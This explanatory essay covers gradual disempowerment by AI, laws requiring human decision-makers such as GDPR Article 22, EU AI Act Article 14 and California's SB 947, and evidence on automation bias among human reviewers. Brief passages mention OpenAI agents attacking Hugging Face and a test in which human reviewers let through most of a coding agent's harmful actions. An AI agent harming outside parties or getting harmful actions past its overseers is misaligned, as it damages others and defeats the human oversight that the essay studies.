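Another objection, from a reader in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people with truthful and capable personal AI advisers would learn that they were losing power and do something about it. Shareholders and politicians like having power, so even selfish people would reject arrangements that took it away. On this view, humanity as a whole is safe from gradual disempowerment once developers can align an AI system with one person at a reasonable cost, although some people might still seize power from others.

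In the paper's defense, knowing about a trap may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose ten companies each learn from their advisers that handing every decision to AI will eventually leave their directors powerless. A company that holds back alone loses customers in the meantime, so all ten may go ahead anyway. If half the companies let their advisers negotiate an agreement and the other half refuse to take part, the race to hand over decisions continues. The outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate, which is also what Tang and plex conclude.

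Another reply is that the advisers might not serve the people they advise. Companies and governments deploy many AI systems for their own purposes, and a large organisation's interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. One participant imagined asking an AI system how to stop gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, the system says that the government needs drastic reform but that the system's overseers won't let it help with that, and it offers mental health advice instead.

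The critics' argument is stronger when applied to the most powerful people, who can demand advisers loyal to themselves and have the means to act on what they learn. Most people have neither advantage. A truthful adviser might tell a dismissed warehouse worker exactly how changes in the economy were making them worse off, without giving them any way to change it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, prejudiced or incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern in their interests better than they could. Someone who cares only about how well people fare could accept AI government. Anyone who also values human control would want a way to take the decisions back, which is hard to guarantee once people have lost the skills and leverage to do so.

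The sociological objection is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict that such large changes would provoke. How people interpret a technology influences its effects on them, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. If millions of people came to expect that AI would make them powerless, their reaction could disrupt or reverse the trend long before AI had that ability. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for such a break in social life, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

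Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The history of weapons only partly supports this. People could have chosen not to build nuclear weapons, but fear of what their rivals would build made that choice much harder.

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to slide into powerlessness without serious opposition. But whether the opposition succeeds depends on when it comes, because strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve in the army all work by withholding something others need. In the economy in the table, a general strike at the early stage would cut output by half and the owners would have to negotiate, but at the later stage they would lose only 1% of output and could wait for the strikers to run out of money.

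## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Even when owners can outlast a strike, the law may still require a person in a job that a machine could do better or more cheaply. But that requirement is worth little if the person can't affect the result.

A law can require a person to make a decision, to review one that software proposes, or only to be able to intervene. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. A loan officer who must decide weighs the application and may reach a different answer. One who must review the recommendation checks it before the bank acts. One who only has to be able to intervene may never see the application unless the applicant complains.

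| Law | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Decide, with exceptions where a person only has to step in on request | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to intervene | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 947 | Review | July 2027 |

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is a standard example. According to GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, a company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must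 still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word is difficult to interpret. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated if it takes place without human intervention. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a bank can't escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal, because the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score, so having an employee at the end of the process doesn't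 necessarily make the decision human.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These let companies leave most significant decisions to software, provided that the people affected can object and have a human intervene if they ask.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule, Article 22, by letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the proposed changes to the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise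 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides pass a new law, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### The ability to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

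In most cases, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions. One person could oversee software that screens thousands of applicants, as long as the oversight was still effective. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

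The ability to stop a system is useful only if somebody notices a problem in time. OpenAI failed to notice the problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the text that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026. The law still requires a human role, but developers and employers have another 12 to 16 months before these duties apply.

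### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on 30 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, claimed in its press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* that the act would be the first such law in the United States.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

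SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse employee's scanner fails for two hours a day, and software reports the employee as idle. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same gaps and confirm the report, while one who asks the supervisor may learn that the scanner is broken. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis, *SB 947* (2026), covers a June draft that required an independent investigation, but legislators removed that wording.

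SB 947's supporters narrowed the bill to get it past Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier version in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom called that version "overly broad" and objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill, unlike SB 947, covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. SB 947 therefore does not provide a human reviewer for job applicants rejected by software or for delivery drivers who work as contractors.

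The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes $20 of staff time, an employer who considers only that penalty saves money by skipping reviews unless the chance of getting caught is above 4%. Lawsuits could make violations much more expensive, because courts can award punitive damages and legal fees. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

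A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff and which job functions it takes over. Under the two laws, a person must check software-generated grounds for dismissing one warehouse worker, but the employer can replace the whole warehouse staff with robots if it gives proper notice.

### Approving what the machine proposes

A legally required reviewer may still add nothing because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when other evidence counts against it. This tendency is partly reasonable. If software is right in 99 cases out of 100, a reviewer who handles 160 cases a day will see only one or two errors, and will nearly always be right to approve. But the habit of approving also makes the reviewer likely to miss those errors.

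In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested how AI recommendations affect people's hiring decisions. They asked 528 people to choose among comparable candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. People assigned to check such a system for discrimination could therefore end up approving its biased recommendations.

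Errors in AI advice can mislead doctors too. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The sample is small, and errors in half the cases are far more than a hospital would tolerate. But frequent errors should be easier to notice, so physicians might be even less alert with a system that rarely fails.

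Experience seems to make people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but many experienced people still do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

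The test in which paid participants let through most of a coding agent's harmful actions supports the same conclusion. However, the participants may have had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting their own company's files.

These experiments show that having a competent person review a machine's output doesn't guarantee an independent check. We can't infer from them how often real overseers fail, because no participant risked losing a job or had to face the person affected.

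Evidence from actual decisions is harder to interpret. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did in fewer than one case in 100. Clerks would also make few changes if the software were accurate, so the figure alone doesn't prove they approved results without thinking. But they reportedly had little time and feared having to justify changes to their supervisors, both of which make it harder to check results independently.

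### Sixteen thousand cases a day

Suppose software at a benefits agency decides 16,000 claims a day. A person who needs three minutes to check a claim can check 160 in eight hours, so the agency needs 100 reviewers. If it employs only one, it could still tell the public that a human being reviews every decision, but that person would have 1.8 seconds for each claim, hardly enough to open the file.

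If 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 160 errors a day. A hundred reviewers who each catch 60% of the errors they see would correct 96 of them, while the single reviewer would correct almost none.

The agency could also use people more selectively, to hear appeals or check a random sample. Suppose 1% of claimants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour.

| Arrangement | Cases a person examines each day | Reviewers needed | What the arrangement misses |
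|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every case | 16,000 | 100 | Errors that reviewers approve |
| Half an hour on every appeal | 160 | 10 | Errors in cases where nobody appeals |
| Three minutes on a random sample | 160 | 1 | Nearly all individual errors |

If a software fault affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 160 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. A sample can therefore reveal the fault, but it will include only about one in 100 of the people the fault harms. Appeals can help those people directly, as long as they know something went wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. An agency that used both sampling and appeals would need 11 reviewers instead of 100.

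### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies comply. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His first objection is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, because they often defer to an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes override its good advice. His second is that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable, because both the agency and the company that sold it the software can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

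The second objection depends heavily on the first. If reviewers caught most serious errors, their presence would be a good reason to trust the system. But an agency doesn't normally have to show that its reviewers do this, so it can gain public trust even if they don't.

Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public should then be able to examine and reject the plan before the agency starts. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let software decide alone. His proposal would move some human judgment from individual cases to the choice of system, where a few people can prevent thousands of errors. It would also give the public more control than a reviewer has, since a reviewer can usually reject only individual results.

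A human reviewer can be blamed when a system they had little control over fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

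A fatal crash in 2018 fits her description fairly well. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

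The driver was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours while a car mostly drove itself, which people do badly. The benefits agency's single reviewer would be in an even worse position. The rule makes that person necessary, but 1.8 seconds gives them almost no control over any decision they might have to answer for.

### How to make the reviewer matter

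Defenders of human oversight can reply that bad arrangements caused these failures, and that reviewers with better training, more time and real authority would do better. The Pakistani physicians' results suggest that training and time may not be enough, since they had 20 hours of training and averaged more than 12 minutes per case. However, the experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have helped them even though it didn't protect them completely.

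The order of work may matter as much as the amount of time. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether defendants were guilty, and gave them supposed AI advice either before or after they made their own judgment. Participants judged less accurately when wrong advice came first. An employer could therefore have managers form their own opinion of an employee's record before seeing the software's recommendation, though this takes longer than checking a recommendation.

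Authority means more than permission to disagree. A clerk who has to write a page of reasons to reject a recommendation, but only has to press a key to accept it, will probably accept too many. The agency could require equally detailed reasons for accepting and rejecting, and stop counting rejections against clerks. It could also test whether review works by adding cases with known errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of bags. If reviewers miss 90 out of 100 planted errors, the agency knows its oversight is failing. Such tests would make Green's demand for evidence fairly easy to meet.

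Even excellent reviewers may miss a fault in a method used for every case. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's tax records with their benefit claims and averaged their yearly income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would then treat benefits they had properly received while unemployed as a debt. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people this way.

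A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic in such a case would find nothing wrong, because $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000. A reviewer who asked for payslips would find the error, but would have to find it again in every similar case. Someone who reviewed the whole method could have stopped it before it produced any debts. This is a strong argument for reviewing systems as well as individual cases, though the reviewer who asks for payslips may be the first to realise that the system needs reviewing.

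### What the cost buys

One objection to these rules is that human review is slow and expensive. If each of the agency's 100 reviewers costs $300 a day, reviewing every case costs $30,000 a day. That is only $1.88 per case, but about $313 for each of the 96 errors the reviewers correct. Better software weakens the case for review, as it did with the invented firm's reviewer. At an error rate of 0.1%, each correction would cost $3,125. An agency might pay that much to correct a decision about someone's only income, but not one about a parking permit.

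Supporters of these laws answer that the money spent on human decision-makers also provides accountability and a right to be heard. If software reports an employee as absent, and she was in hospital, she needs to be able to tell someone who can change the decision. A court or a journalist can also question a named official who has to give reasons. These benefits don't shrink in proportion to the error rate, since a person who loses their job may want an explanation even when the decision is correct.

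The reply is much stronger for appeals than for universal review. The ten people who hear appeals speak with claimants, whereas someone who spends three minutes approving a file does not. The appeals staff cost the agency $3,000 a day, or about 19 cents for each of its 16,000 decisions. Accountability also requires that the official who signs a decision had real power over it. If they didn't, questioning them will only produce another moral crumple zone.

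AI may eventually be able to hear appeals too, asking for missing facts, explaining the decision and correcting mistakes, perhaps more patiently than a tired official. The case for requiring a human would then depend on whether people think they are owed an answer from a person who shares responsibility for the decision. Some would gladly give that up for a faster and more accurate result, while others would see it as part of being a citizen.

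Rivals can't always undercut organisations that follow these laws. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so a lender can't escape Article 22 by moving its servers abroad. SB 947 covers all employers in California, with a few exceptions, such as some federal defence work and workplaces where a union agreement waives the law and provides other protection. Within those limits, competitors can't lawfully gain an advantage by dropping the human reviewer. Businesses can still press legislators to reduce the burden, and Newsom's veto in 2025 shows that this objection can succeed even before a rule takes effect.
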